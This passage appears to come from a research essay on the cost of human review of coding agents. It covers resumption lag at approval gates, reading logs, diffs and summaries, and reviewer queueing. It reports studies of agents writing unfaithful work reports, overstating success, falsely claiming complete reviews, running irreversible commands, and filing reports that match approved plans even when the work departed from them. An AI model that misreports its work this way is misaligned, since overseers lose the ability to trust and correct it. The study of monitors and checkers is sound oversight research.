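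The resumption lag could rise with the number of steps an agent takes between approval gates, even where the time away makes little difference, because each step gives the agent another chance to remove the cues that would remind the reviewer of the task. For example, a developer may have been thinking of a particular function when she last looked at the task. If the agent has since split that function in two and moved it to another file, she no longer has it as a reminder. This is an inference from the theory, and none of these experiments tested it.

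The reviewer may also need to revise the goal. A student returning to the video recorder wants to enter the same programme as before, but the developer, who returns at the first gate intending to have the invoice dates fixed, has to decide about a database format she hadn't considered. She can't make that decision just by remembering her original goal.

Research on developers who oversee agents describes these difficulties but offers little help in timing them. Dhanorkar and colleagues found in interviews that developers struggle to review code written by agents, and that some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. They describe this as a preference for efficient oversight over perfect oversight. Interviews can't measure how long a developer takes to get back into a task. But these interviews suggest caution about any such measurement, because a developer who glances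 at the test results and approves would have a very short lag without having recovered much of the context.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of a reviewer who looks at a compact set of changes after all the tests have passed but cannot tell whether she has seen the riskiest decisions. She might remember exactly what she asked for and still lack information she needs.

The labour formula also leaves out the time the developer needs to resume whatever the approval request interrupted at 10:17. If this takes another minute each time, the four gates take up 24 minutes of her time instead of 20. Someone who only reviews agents' work would avoid this delay, but would still have to switch between different agents' tasks.

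### The effect on growth

When gates are evenly spaced and the lag is the same at each one, the lag adds a fixed amount of time per step, 0.1 minutes in the invoice example. Halving the lag would halve that amount, but the total lag would still grow linearly with the number of steps.

This is true even if the lag keeps rising with time away, as long as the gates are evenly spaced and the waits don't get longer. The developer is away for about 17 minutes before both the third gate and the thirtieth, so time away gives no reason for the lag to differ between them.

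Time away matters when a team spaces approvals further apart on longer tasks. With one plan approval and one final review, a task ten times as long keeps the reviewer away for roughly ten times as long. If the lag rises with the logarithm of time away, as in Monk and colleagues' curve, that tenfold increase adds only a fixed amount to the lag. If the lag rose in proportion to time away, the time spent resuming would grow almost linearly with task length, even with only two gates. It would grow faster than the task only if the lag rose more than proportionally, and the experiments give no evidence of this.

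The more worrying possibility is that the lag rises from gate to gate because the task has become larger and more complicated. The table compares three assumptions about the lag, each starting at one minute. The increments are invented.

| Lag at gate i | Total for 4 gates | Total for 40 gates | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 minute | 4.0 min | 40 min | 10 times |
| 1 + 0.1 ln i minutes | 4.3 min | 51 min | about 12 times |
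| 1 + 0.1(i − 1) minutes | 4.6 min | 118 min | about 26 times |

If the lag grows by six seconds at each gate, the increase is barely noticeable on a short task but nearly triples the total on the long one. At the fortieth gate, the reviewer would need almost five minutes to get back into the task.

Altmann and Trafton's model gives some reason to doubt that old goals alone would produce this steady rise. They calculate the interference from an unlimited number of old goals formed at regular intervals. The interference stays finite if the random fluctuation in activation is small enough, as it is at the value they use, because the oldest goals have decayed too far to compete. By this reasoning, a reviewer should have about as much trouble with leftover goals at the fortieth gate as at the tenth. However, the calculation concerns simple goals a few seconds apart, so it is weak evidence about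 a software project that lasts for days.

A long task may still require the reviewer to remember more decisions, such as which format she rejected and why. If she has to look these up, the extra time counts as catch-up reading, which is more likely than the resumption lag to make review time grow faster than the length of the task.

Placing gates closer together does little to shorten each lag. In the invoice example, halving the spacing cuts the agent's working time between gates from five minutes to two and a half, but the request still waits twelve minutes. The developer's time away therefore falls only from 17 minutes to 14.5, which makes almost no difference to the lag where the curve is flat.

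Monk and colleagues mention one contrary finding, from an earlier experiment by Monk in which more frequent interruptions led to shorter lags, possibly because people who kept switching had learned to rehearse the suspended task. That might apply to a developer who watches the agent and approves an action every few seconds, but it's unlikely to help someone who returns every 15 minutes.

### What shortens the lag

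The best evidence that preparing before an interruption helps comes from Trafton and colleagues. They had 17 employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory plan tank missions on a computer in three 20-minute sessions, each interrupted ten times. In each interruption, participants spent about 30 seconds classifying approaching aircraft and other objects. Eight received an eight-second warning, during which they could look at the screen but not act, and the other nine received none. The software moved the cursor to a corner and deactivated every window to hide the clues people would normally use to find their place.

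Participants talked aloud throughout, so the researchers could hear when they prepared to resume the task. Those who got a warning prepared during an average of 13.5 of their 30 interruptions, compared with 3.1 for those who didn't. Of this preparation, 62% concerned what to do next, and the rest concerned where they were in the task. In the first session, participants who got a warning resumed about four seconds faster.

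By the second session, the difference between the groups was no longer reliable, because the participants without a warning had become faster with practice. The eight-second warning also took longer than the four seconds it saved, although the theory suggests that one or two seconds would have been enough.

A developer can do something similar by leaving a note when she hands over the task, such as "check that other teams' reports still work". This takes a few seconds, and the harness can show the note with the next approval request. She is away for 17 minutes, far longer than the interruptions in the experiment, so a written note should help more than a mental one. The note would also be present both when she leaves the task and when she comes back, as the theory requires of a cue. But the experiment tested only mental preparation, so we can only guess how much a note would help at an approval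 gate.

Trafton and colleagues cite office studies showing that people strongly tend to reach a logical stopping point before they attend to an interruption. If an approval request waits quietly, the developer can finish her paragraph or test first, though the agent waits slightly longer. Approval gates can also be placed at logical stopping points in the agent's work. A gate after the agent has reproduced the fault and before it changes any code gives her one finished piece of work to consider. A gate at exactly step 10 might come halfway through an edit, and she would have to reconstruct what the agent was about to do.

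Reviewers could also return faster if they did something undemanding while the agent worked, judging by the students who had only a blank screen to look at. Few organisations would want this, since they usually delegate tasks to agents to free people for more demanding work. It would make sense only when the next gate is a minute or two away.

Keeping the same reviewer throughout probably matters more than any of these on a long task. A new reviewer has to learn the task's purpose and history from scratch. If a different person handled each of the four gates in the invoice example and read everything from the beginning, they would read 10, 20, 30 and 40 steps, or 100 in total, while a single reviewer who read only new work would read 40. With 40 gates, the totals would be 8,200 steps and 400. A single handover adds much less reading, since someone who takes over halfway through the 400-step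 task has to catch up on the 200 earlier steps only once.

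## What the reviewer reads: full logs, diffs and agent-written summaries

Once the reviewer has remembered the task, she has to find out what the agent did while she was away. How long this takes depends mainly on whether the harness shows her the full log of the agent's steps, a diff (a line-by-line comparison of the files before and after), a summary by the agent, or a layered summary whose parts link to the evidence. A short summary takes a minute or two to read however long the agent has worked, but a reviewer who relies on it may approve a serious mistake that is visible in the log.

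### How the material grows with the task

The log grows with every step. A diff grows only with the net change to the files, because edits the agent later undoes don't appear in it. A fixed-length summary covers a smaller share of the work as the task gets longer. A layered summary keeps a short top level and adds sections beneath it as the task grows.

Suppose an agent runs for 500 steps, each of which adds 150 words to the log. It writes or changes 2,000 lines of code but later deletes or rewrites most of them, leaving a final diff of 600 lines. Its summary is 300 words long. A layered version of the summary adds ten linked sections of 400 words each, and the reviewer opens three. She reads 200 words or ten lines of code a minute. If the run continues to 1,000 steps, the diff grows to 900 lines, and she opens six of the 20 linked sections. These numbers are invented to illustrate how quickly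 the reading times diverge.

| Material | Size at 500 steps | Reading time | Size at 1,000 steps | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | 75,000 words | 375 min | 150,000 words | 750 min |
| Diff | 600 lines | 60 min | 900 lines | 90 min |
| Layered summary, as read | 1,500 words | 7.5 min | 2,700 words | 13.5 min |
| Fixed summary | 300 words | 1.5 min | 300 words | 1.5 min |

People are unlikely to read the full log in one sitting. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* excluded seven logs of more than 200,000 characters, roughly 33,000 words, on the grounds that neither people nor models read that much in one pass. The log in the example is more than twice as long as that 200,000-character cutoff.

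These times assume a single review at the end, when the diff no longer shows edits the agent has undone. Approval gates can increase them, because the reviewer may read those edits before they are undone. With a gate every ten steps and a diff of the latest changes at each one, she might read nearly all 2,000 lines, which would take 200 minutes instead of 60. The invoice example assumed that halving the gate spacing leaves total reading time unchanged, which is too optimistic for diffs when the agent often rewrites its own work.

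Comparing the files with their original state at every gate would be much worse, because the reviewer would reread earlier changes each time. If the diff grew evenly to 600 lines over 50 gates, she would read 12 lines at the first gate, 24 at the second and so on, for a total of 15,300 lines. Fixed-length summaries also lose much of their advantage with 50 gates, since reading them all takes 75 minutes.

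Large changes burdened reviewers long before agents wrote code, and the established advice was to split them up. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. The developers reported that writing code with AI had added to the burden, partly because the changes were larger and more numerous.

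### What logs and diffs hide

Evidence of an error is hard to find in a long log. In 72% of the failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the log contained evidence against the agent's error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A person reading the log might have noticed it. But participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they reviewed long lists of actions, and many did the task themselves instead.

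A diff leaves out every action that doesn't change the files, such as emailing a customer, reading confidential data or running a test that failed. The agent that renamed its own account never obtained the code repository it was looking for, so a diff of that repository would have shown nothing.

Some of these actions are destructive. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 355,942 actions from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers recorded in their own projects. Of these actions, 1,148 (0.3%) matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting whole folders or overwriting the history of a shared repository. A reviewer who sees only the final code change could miss many of these commands.

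A diff also doesn't show code that the agent should have changed but didn't. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that raised a service's default limit from 100 search results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The changed line was fine, but the new default had no effect because the web page's code, in a file outside the diff, still requested 100 results each time.

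### How far to trust the agent's account

The agent's summary leaves out far more. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the agent took a median of 59 actions and made a median of four claims in its final message. On average, those claims referred to 9.4% of the actions. An AI model that saw only the final message could reconstruct little of the mix of actions, scoring 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

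Much of this omission is harmless, because reviewers don't need to know about every file search. But a report that leaves out many actions isn't a useful warning sign. Reports omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions.

A more serious problem for approval gates is that reports matched the work when agents followed their original plans, but resembled the plans more than the work as agents departed further from them. A reviewer who had approved the plan would therefore tend to get a reassuring report when the agent had departed from it. The measure is coarse, because it reduces all work to six types of action, and it compares the order of the work without checking whether individual claims are true.

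Yang and colleagues checked the claims in a sample of 435 work reports, also from SWE-chat, and found that 37% of the reports contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or didn't support. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69% overstated the success of the work. For example, one agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but it had sent the changes to the wrong repository.

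Agent-written summaries look more reliable in studies of pull requests. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) found a serious mismatch between description and code in only 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests by agents, ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. When annotators sorted 432 wholly or partly mismatched descriptions, the most common fault was claiming a change the agent never made (45%), followed by understating how much had changed (22%).

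*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also concluded that agents' descriptions generally fit their changes, with average similarity scores slightly above those for human authors. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) suggests that agents compare better with people when describing smaller pieces of work. Agents' messages for individual commits (saved sets of changes) scored 0.72 for similarity to the code, against 0.68 for people's, but their descriptions of whole pull requests matched the commits slightly less well than people's did, at 0.86 against 0.88.

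The 1.7% and 37% figures differ mostly because the researchers counted different things. Gong and colleagues used an automatic score that checks, for instance, whether a description that mentions tests comes with changes to test files. In their validation sample, the score found 55% of the clear mismatches, and 74% of its flags were correct. Correcting for both error rates would raise the 1.7% only to between 2% and 3%. But a description can match the diff and still be wrong about whether the change works. The agent that raised the search limit would probably have passed this check. The 37% figure is more relevant to a reviewer deciding whether to approve, although most of the reports in that sample contained no unfaithful claim and some false claims are minor, such as a wrong count of to-do items.

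Agents also exaggerate how much they have read. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents based on 12 models to review sets of files that fitted within each model's context. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent never opened at least one file. In 53% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have done a complete review, and in another 27% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. The researchers designed demanding tasks because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary work.

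Agents' admissions of failure seem much more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where agents had to build other agents, the records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. With so few admissions, their true error rate could still be around one in eight, but a reviewer with little time should probably spend it on claims of success.

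### A summary with links to the evidence

A layered summary might be quick to read and still let the reviewer check its claims. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* with a benchmark called AgentMonBench. The benchmark tests AI models as monitors, not human reviewers. Each model reads a code repository or a session log and has to identify decisions that the user should check, along with the evidence for them.

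The benchmark has three sets of 100 cases. In SpecGAP, the researchers delete several requirements from a task document, and the monitor has to notice behaviour in the code that the document no longer covers. In SilentSwap, they make five changes to the code's behaviour that don't make any existing test fail. FeedbackTrace uses real sessions from SWE-chat, cut off just before the user objected to something, and the monitor has to find the decision that led to the objection.

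The Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph organises the material before the monitor reads it. Ordinary software splits a session log into pieces of evidence and records where each came from. It joins the user's demand, the agent's action and the response into one "behaviour", groups behaviours that serve the same objective, and records the links between groups. For code, a behaviour consists of a condition, an operation and a result. No model writes any of this, so unlike an agent's summary, the graph can't contain an invented claim of success.

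The table gives the scores for finding the right evidence, first from the original material and then with the graph. A score of 1 is perfect. For SpecGAP, the score combines how many of the right places in the code the monitor found with how many of its suggestions were right. For SilentSwap, it measures how much the lines the monitor cited overlap with the changed lines. For FeedbackTrace, it is the share of sessions in which the monitor cited at least one correct piece of evidence.

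| Monitor | SpecGAP | SilentSwap | FeedbackTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.50 → 0.57 | 0.46 → 0.67 | 0.55 → 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.37 → 0.41 | 0.29 → 0.43 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 0.68 | 0.55 → 0.61 |

The graph helps all three monitors find evidence, but it doesn't necessarily help them understand it. On SilentSwap, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for explaining what had changed stayed at 0.60, even though it located the changes much better with the graph. Two other AI models graded the explanations, so those scores are less certain than the ones in the table.

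Longer sessions were harder to monitor even with the graph. Without it, the FeedbackTrace score, averaged over three monitors, fell from 0.67 for the shortest third of sessions to 0.42 for the longest third. The graph raised the score for the longest third to 0.53, still well below 0.67. If human reviewers respond in the same way, a layered summary would make long logs easier to review, but still harder than short ones. The experiment didn't test whether they do, or whether a summary saves anyone time.

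### Missing defects in a short piece of code

Reviewers can miss a serious problem even when they have very little to read. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent on six short Python tasks, each involving a single function. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, failed the automatic checks on two, and passed the checks but contained a silent defect on the other two. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

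Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was nearly as high when they missed the defect as when they fixed it.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory checks, but their extra checks were often too general to reveal the defect, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's billing function ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have revealed this, because the balance should have been zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise what it meant.

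Those who fixed the defect averaged 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who didn't. The longer time includes repairing the code, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of reading would have caught the rest. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

After seeing their first-round results, participants fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second round of three tasks, up from 28%. They checked no more often, but their checks were better at exposing the defect. Reviewers might therefore gain more from a list of untested requirements than from a shorter account of what the agent did.

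### Whether summaries save time

There is less evidence on whether better material makes reviews faster. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) comes closest to testing this directly. In its experiment, 20 participants answered questions about ten recorded agent runs, using either a visual display of the steps or the coding tool's ordinary log. The paper concludes that the display helped people understand the runs and locate errors more accurately and quickly. The display's developers ran the test themselves, and it compared two ways of showing the steps, not a summary with a full log. The redesigned display in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* saved time but did not make people more accurate.

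Misleading descriptions might also slow reviews. Gong and colleagues found that pull requests with seriously mismatched descriptions took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. Reviewers accepted 28% of the mismatched requests and 80% of the others. But most of the time to merge is spent waiting, and an agent that writes misleading descriptions may also write worse code. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the size and type of the change, although GitHub Copilot's mismatched requests merged faster. The Copilot result is based on only eight merged cases.

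An unfaithful report also causes extra work when somebody notices it. In the cases that Yang and colleagues followed, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded response and execution time. The median time was 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases pull up the average. These times exclude the time the user spent reading the agent's answers and writing the next message, so the total time could be considerably longer.

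### When a shorter read is worth the risk

Whether a reviewer should read the summary or the diff depends on how much time the summary saves and how much more often it leads her to miss a serious wrong decision. Let t be the minutes she saves at a gate, b the chance that the work contains a serious wrong decision, and u the added chance that she misses such a decision. The two choices cost the same when the loss from a missed decision is

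$$L = \frac{t}{b\,u}$$

with L in minutes of work. If the loss would be smaller than this, the summary is the better choice. If it would be larger, she should read the diff.

In the 500-step run, the summary saves 58.5 minutes. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the work contains a serious wrong decision, and that a reviewer misses it 60% of the time when reading the diff and 90% of the time when reading only the summary. The 60% is about the rate at which participants missed silent defects in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. Then b is 0.05 and u is 0.3, so the break-even loss is 3,900 minutes, or 65 hours of work.

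The layered summary takes 7.5 minutes. If the reviewer misses 75% of serious wrong decisions with it, she should use the plain summary when missing one would cause less than about 13 hours of work, the layered summary between 13 and 117 hours, and the diff above that. By this calculation, the plain summary is good enough for a change to an internal report that anyone can reverse in an afternoon, but not for a change that could corrupt customer data.

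These thresholds depend on the miss rates for full logs, diffs and summaries, and no study has measured all three on the same task. If the summary raised the miss rate by only 10 percentage points compared with the diff, the break-even loss between them would triple to 195 hours. If the chance of a serious wrong decision were 1% instead of 5%, the break-even loss would be five times as high. A team could estimate its own miss rates by hiding known mistakes in a few finished tasks and giving different reviewers the log, the diff or the summary.

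Task length has only a modest effect on what the reviewer should read. If the chance of a serious wrong decision at each step stays the same, doubling the task to 1,000 steps nearly doubles the chance of at least one such decision, to about 10%. The time saved by not reading the full log also doubles, so the break-even loss for the log hardly changes. The diff grows only by half, from 600 lines to 900, because some of the edits cancel out, so the loss at which the reviewer should choose it over the layered summary falls from 117 hours to about 87. This assumes that she reads 900 lines as carefully as 600, which is doubtful once she is tired.

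Averages are also a poor guide where a single mistake could be catastrophic. A reviewer could read the full record for actions that are hard to undo, which are a small share of the total, and the summary for the rest. The harness can identify these actions from the log, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent to mention them.

### Whether links, tests or a second model restore what a summary loses

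Supporters of short summaries can reply that other safeguards would catch what the reviewer doesn't read. The simplest is links to the evidence, which would quickly expose some false claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a session in which the agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the text of the test files. Anyone who followed a link from that claim would have seen that no test had run.

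But links in an agent's summary lead only to things the agent chose to mention, and the average report referred to fewer than one action in ten. A link can also lead to real evidence for a different claim. The 225 passing tests in the "Done" report were real, and a reviewer who opened them would probably have felt reassured. Links that software generates from the full log, as in the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, aren't limited to what the agent chose to mention, but the reviewer still has to open them and interpret what she finds.

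Automatic tests are very effective for the behaviour they cover. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people readily noticed faults that caused a visible failure. But a serious mistake can lie outside the tests. All 500 changes in SilentSwap passed the existing tests, though each failed a test that the researchers wrote for it. Tests can replace some reading if somebody derives them from the requirements before the agent starts. They offer less protection if the agent writes them afterwards, since it may overlook the same case in the tests that it overlooked in the work. Even a thorough set of tests won't usually reveal that the agent sent a message to the wrong person.

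A second model that compares the report with the log looks more promising. Yang and colleagues built a checker with GPT-6 Astra and instructed it to look for the kinds of false claim they had found earlier. It caught 87% of unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model was given only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, those figures fell to 60% and 79%, so simply asking another model to check the report loses much of the benefit. The researchers developed and tested the checker on sessions from the same collection, and it might do worse on other sessions.

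Checking the summary for false claims could change the break-even calculation considerably. If half of the serious wrong decisions lead to a false claim in the summary, the checker catches 87% of those, and the reviewer acts on every correct alarm, her miss rate with the summary would fall from 90% to about 51%, which is better than the 60% assumed for the diff. If only a fifth of serious wrong decisions lead to a false claim, the miss rate would be 74%. Nobody has measured that share. The checker also can't flag a decision that the summary leaves out.

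To find omitted decisions, a model has to search the log itself, which is the task in FeedbackTrace. GPT-5.6 Sol with the graph cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 61% of sessions, so in many of the others it would have given the user no useful evidence. A model that reports no problems may also not have checked everything. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate parts of a review to other agents, the agents opened more of the files but still reported half of the incomplete reviews as complete. The harness should therefore record which files and steps the second model opened and show the reviewer any it skipped.

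Checking by AI hasn't clearly reduced the burden on human reviewers so far. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI to review code found it no easier to keep up with the volume of pull requests than those who didn't. Developers who were already struggling may have been more likely to adopt it, which would hide a real benefit. Somebody also has to read the second model's alarms, so a team should subtract the minutes this takes from t before deciding whether the summary is worth it.

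## Waiting for the reviewer

In the invoice example, the agent spent 48 of the 88 minutes waiting for the developer to open its requests, which is more than its running time and her review time combined. This waiting can grow much faster than the length of the task if she also reviews other tasks.

### Three reasons for the wait

A request waits because the reviewer hasn't noticed it, is busy with other reviews, or is off duty. *Oversight Has a Capacity* points out that approval gates are usually judged as if the reviewer were always available.

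If the reviewer takes twelve minutes to notice each request, a task with ten times as many requests has ten times as much of this delay. Some requests also wait after she has seen them. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who described putting off or passing on AI-written pull requests that came without a rationale or evidence of testing. These are self-reports, partly about hypothetical scenarios, so they don't show how often this happens.

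The delay when a reviewer is off duty barely depends on the size of the request. Suppose the developer works from 9:00 to 17:00 and starts the invoice task at 15:45. The agent reaches the fourth gate at 16:56. She would normally notice the request at 17:08, but she has left by then, so it waits until 9:00 the next day. The task takes over 17 hours instead of 88 minutes because of a decision that needs five minutes of her time. On a Friday, the last request would wait 64 hours. With a gate every 20 steps instead of every ten, she would have merged the change at 16:45.

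An 88-minute task that starts at a random time in an eight-hour day has about an 18% chance of running past closing time. A task half as long has about a 9% chance, so the expected overnight delay grows roughly in proportion to length. Very long tasks are held up every night and weekend, when an agent without approval gates could keep working. A 40-hour working week takes up 168 hours of clock time, so such a task takes about 4.2 times its working time, however long it is.

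### A queue with one reviewer

The delay from other reviews behaves differently, and queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why. Let λ be the average number of requests that arrive per minute and v the average time a review takes, from resuming the task to the decision. The reviewer's *utilisation* is the share of her available time that reviews take up:

$$\rho = \lambda v$$

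If the reviewer has 480 minutes a day and receives 40 requests that take six minutes each, she needs 240 minutes, so ρ, the fraction of her time spent on requests, is 0.5. Some requests wait even though half her time is free, because two or three sometimes arrive close together.

The average wait q follows from a short argument. A request spends q + v minutes with her in total, first waiting and then under review. If λ requests arrive per minute and each stays that long, there are on average λ(q + v) requests in front of her at any moment. A new request that arrives at a random time finds that many ahead of it, and each needs v minutes. Therefore

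$$q = \lambda (q + v)\,v = \rho\,(q + v), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,v$$

The request already under review also counts as needing v more minutes. This is correct if review times follow an exponential distribution, the usual assumption in this model, in which most reviews are short and a few are long.

At 50% utilisation, the average wait is as long as one review. At 80% it is as long as four reviews, at 90% nine and at 95% nineteen. Near full load, halving the reviewer's spare time roughly doubles the wait, as it does between 90% and 95%.

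### Longer tasks, longer waits at every gate

Suppose one reviewer receives four tasks a day, has 480 minutes to review them, and spends six minutes on each gate. If the tasks get longer but the gate spacing stays the same, each task has more gates.

| Gates per task | Review time needed per day | Utilisation | Mean wait per gate | Total wait per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 min | 25% | 2 min | 10 min |
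| 10 | 240 min | 50% | 6 min | 60 min |
| 15 | 360 min | 75% | 18 min | 270 min |
| 19 | 456 min | 95% | 114 min | 2,166 min |

Doubling the number of gates from five to ten makes the total wait six times as long. Going from 15 gates to 19 makes the task only 27% longer but multiplies the wait by eight, to about four and a half working days. The reviewer's work grows linearly, from 30 minutes per task with five gates to 114 minutes with 19.

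More generally, with A tasks a day, G gates per task and D minutes of reviewer time,

$$\text{Total wait per task} = \frac{A\,G^2 v^2}{D - A\,G\,v}$$

The numerator grows with the square of the number of gates, G, because a longer task has more waits and each wait is longer. The denominator is the reviewer's spare time, which shrinks as G increases. The total wait therefore grows faster than linearly with G, even when the reviewer has plenty of time.

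The example generously assumes that the reviewer has a full day for reviews. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, the median developer reported reviewing for six to ten hours a week. If the reviewer had only two hours a day, five gates per task would be enough to fill them.

At 20 gates per task, she needs all 480 minutes and the average wait has no upper limit. With more gates, a backlog builds up. At 21 per task, she would fall four requests further behind each day and have 80 waiting after four weeks. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) includes such a backlog in its simulation of a software team, carrying unresolved requests over from one work period to the next. In the simulation, agents also ask for help more often as technical debt (shortcuts that make code harder to change) accumulates, so a struggling team would fall behind faster.

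### Irregular arrivals and reviews

Reviews and arrivals can be more or less regular than the simple formula assumes. Kingman's approximation corrects for this:

$$q \approx \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{c_a^2 + c_s^2}{2} \cdot v$$

Here $c_a$ is the standard deviation of the times between arrivals divided by their average (the coefficient of variation), and $c_s$ is the same ratio for review times. Both equal 1 under the simple formula's assumptions, so the middle factor is also 1. The approximation is most accurate when the reviewer is busy.

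If every review took exactly six minutes, $c_s$ would be 0 and all the waits in the table would halve. But a few reviews probably take much longer than the rest. If nine in ten take three minutes and the tenth takes 33, the average is still six, but $c_s^2$ is 2.25. At 75% utilisation, the mean wait then rises from 18 minutes to about 29. Bursts of requests also lengthen waits, for instance when a whole team starts its agents after the morning meeting.

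*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses the same mathematics to show that AI can save a team time on the average task and still make tasks wait longer. In its main example, doing a task by hand takes about an hour, with little variation. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but in 15% of drafts the reviewer misses an error that later creates extra work. The average time per task falls to 0.85 hours, while the squared coefficient of variation rises from 0.10 to 1.25.

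When 0.5 new tasks arrive per hour, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes for the manual team and 42 for the team with AI. The team with AI has shorter waits only above about 0.76 tasks per hour, when the manual team is so close to its limit that saving time on the average task matters more than the variation in how long tasks take. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. But an error that a reviewer misses at an approval gate could also lengthen waits, since the rework sends more requests to the same reviewer's queue.

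### When the wait stays bounded

The 114-minute wait depends on three assumptions: tasks arrive at random, review times vary widely, and the queue has settled into a steady state. The last assumption matters most at high utilisation. At 95%, the queue would need roughly 20 working days to settle, so a team this busy for only a week would usually see shorter waits than those in the table.

The table also assumes that new tasks keep arriving no matter how many are unfinished. In the steady state with 19 gates per task, about 20 tasks would be in progress at once. Many developers instead run only a few agents and start a new task when an old one ends.

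This makes a large difference because an agent waiting for approval doesn't file another request. With four tasks in progress, at most three other requests can be ahead of a new one, so the average wait can't exceed 18 minutes. If each agent runs for about five minutes between gates, the standard model for a fixed number of tasks gives an average wait of about 13 minutes, with the reviewer busy 99% of the time. A task with 19 gates then waits about 250 minutes in total instead of 2,166.

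In this model, the wait per gate is the same whether a task has five gates or 50, so total waiting time grows linearly with task length. Short tasks wait longer than in the table, 13 minutes per gate instead of two, because the developer replaces each finished task immediately and so has almost no spare time.

Limiting the number of tasks in progress doesn't create any reviewer time. If an agent handles every customer complaint and complaints keep arriving, a limit of four tasks means that some complaints wait to be started instead of waiting for approval. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines several failures, including oversight reaching capacity before people can intervene. A limit does prevent half-finished work from piling up, which matters if an agent has already changed something that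 other people use.

### Review delays at one company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per active developer had roughly doubled by the end of that period. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer doubled.

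To study delay, He and colleagues compared pull requests that the company had labelled as created by AI with others by the same author in the same month, controlling for size. They divided the time from the first commit to the merge into three phases. These are the differences after June 2025:

| Phase | AI-labelled pull requests |
|---|---|
| Coding: first commit to opening the pull request | about 3% shorter |
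| Pickup: opening to first human review | about 15% longer |
| Review: first human review to merge or closure | about 20% longer |
| Whole cycle | about 22% longer |

Each percentage comes from a separate regression on logarithms, so the figure for the whole cycle can be higher than the figure for any of its parts. Pickup is the closest match to queueing delay, although the study doesn't separate requests that nobody had noticed from those that arrived while reviewers were busy or at home. The review phase also includes waiting, for example when a reviewer asks a question and the author takes an hour to answer.

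The comparison can't show how much the doubled load slowed everyone down, because pull requests from the same month share the same queue. The comparison is also correlational, and AI-labelled changes may be more complex in ways that size doesn't capture.

Changes over time better show the pressure on the queue. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a human review with written comments took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the same threshold peaked near 66 hours and then fell, mainly because more changes skipped human review with written comments. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

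Skipping some reviews can be a rational response to a long queue. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer should examine an AI output only if the chance of an error exceeds

$$\pi^* = \frac{\theta}{\kappa K}$$

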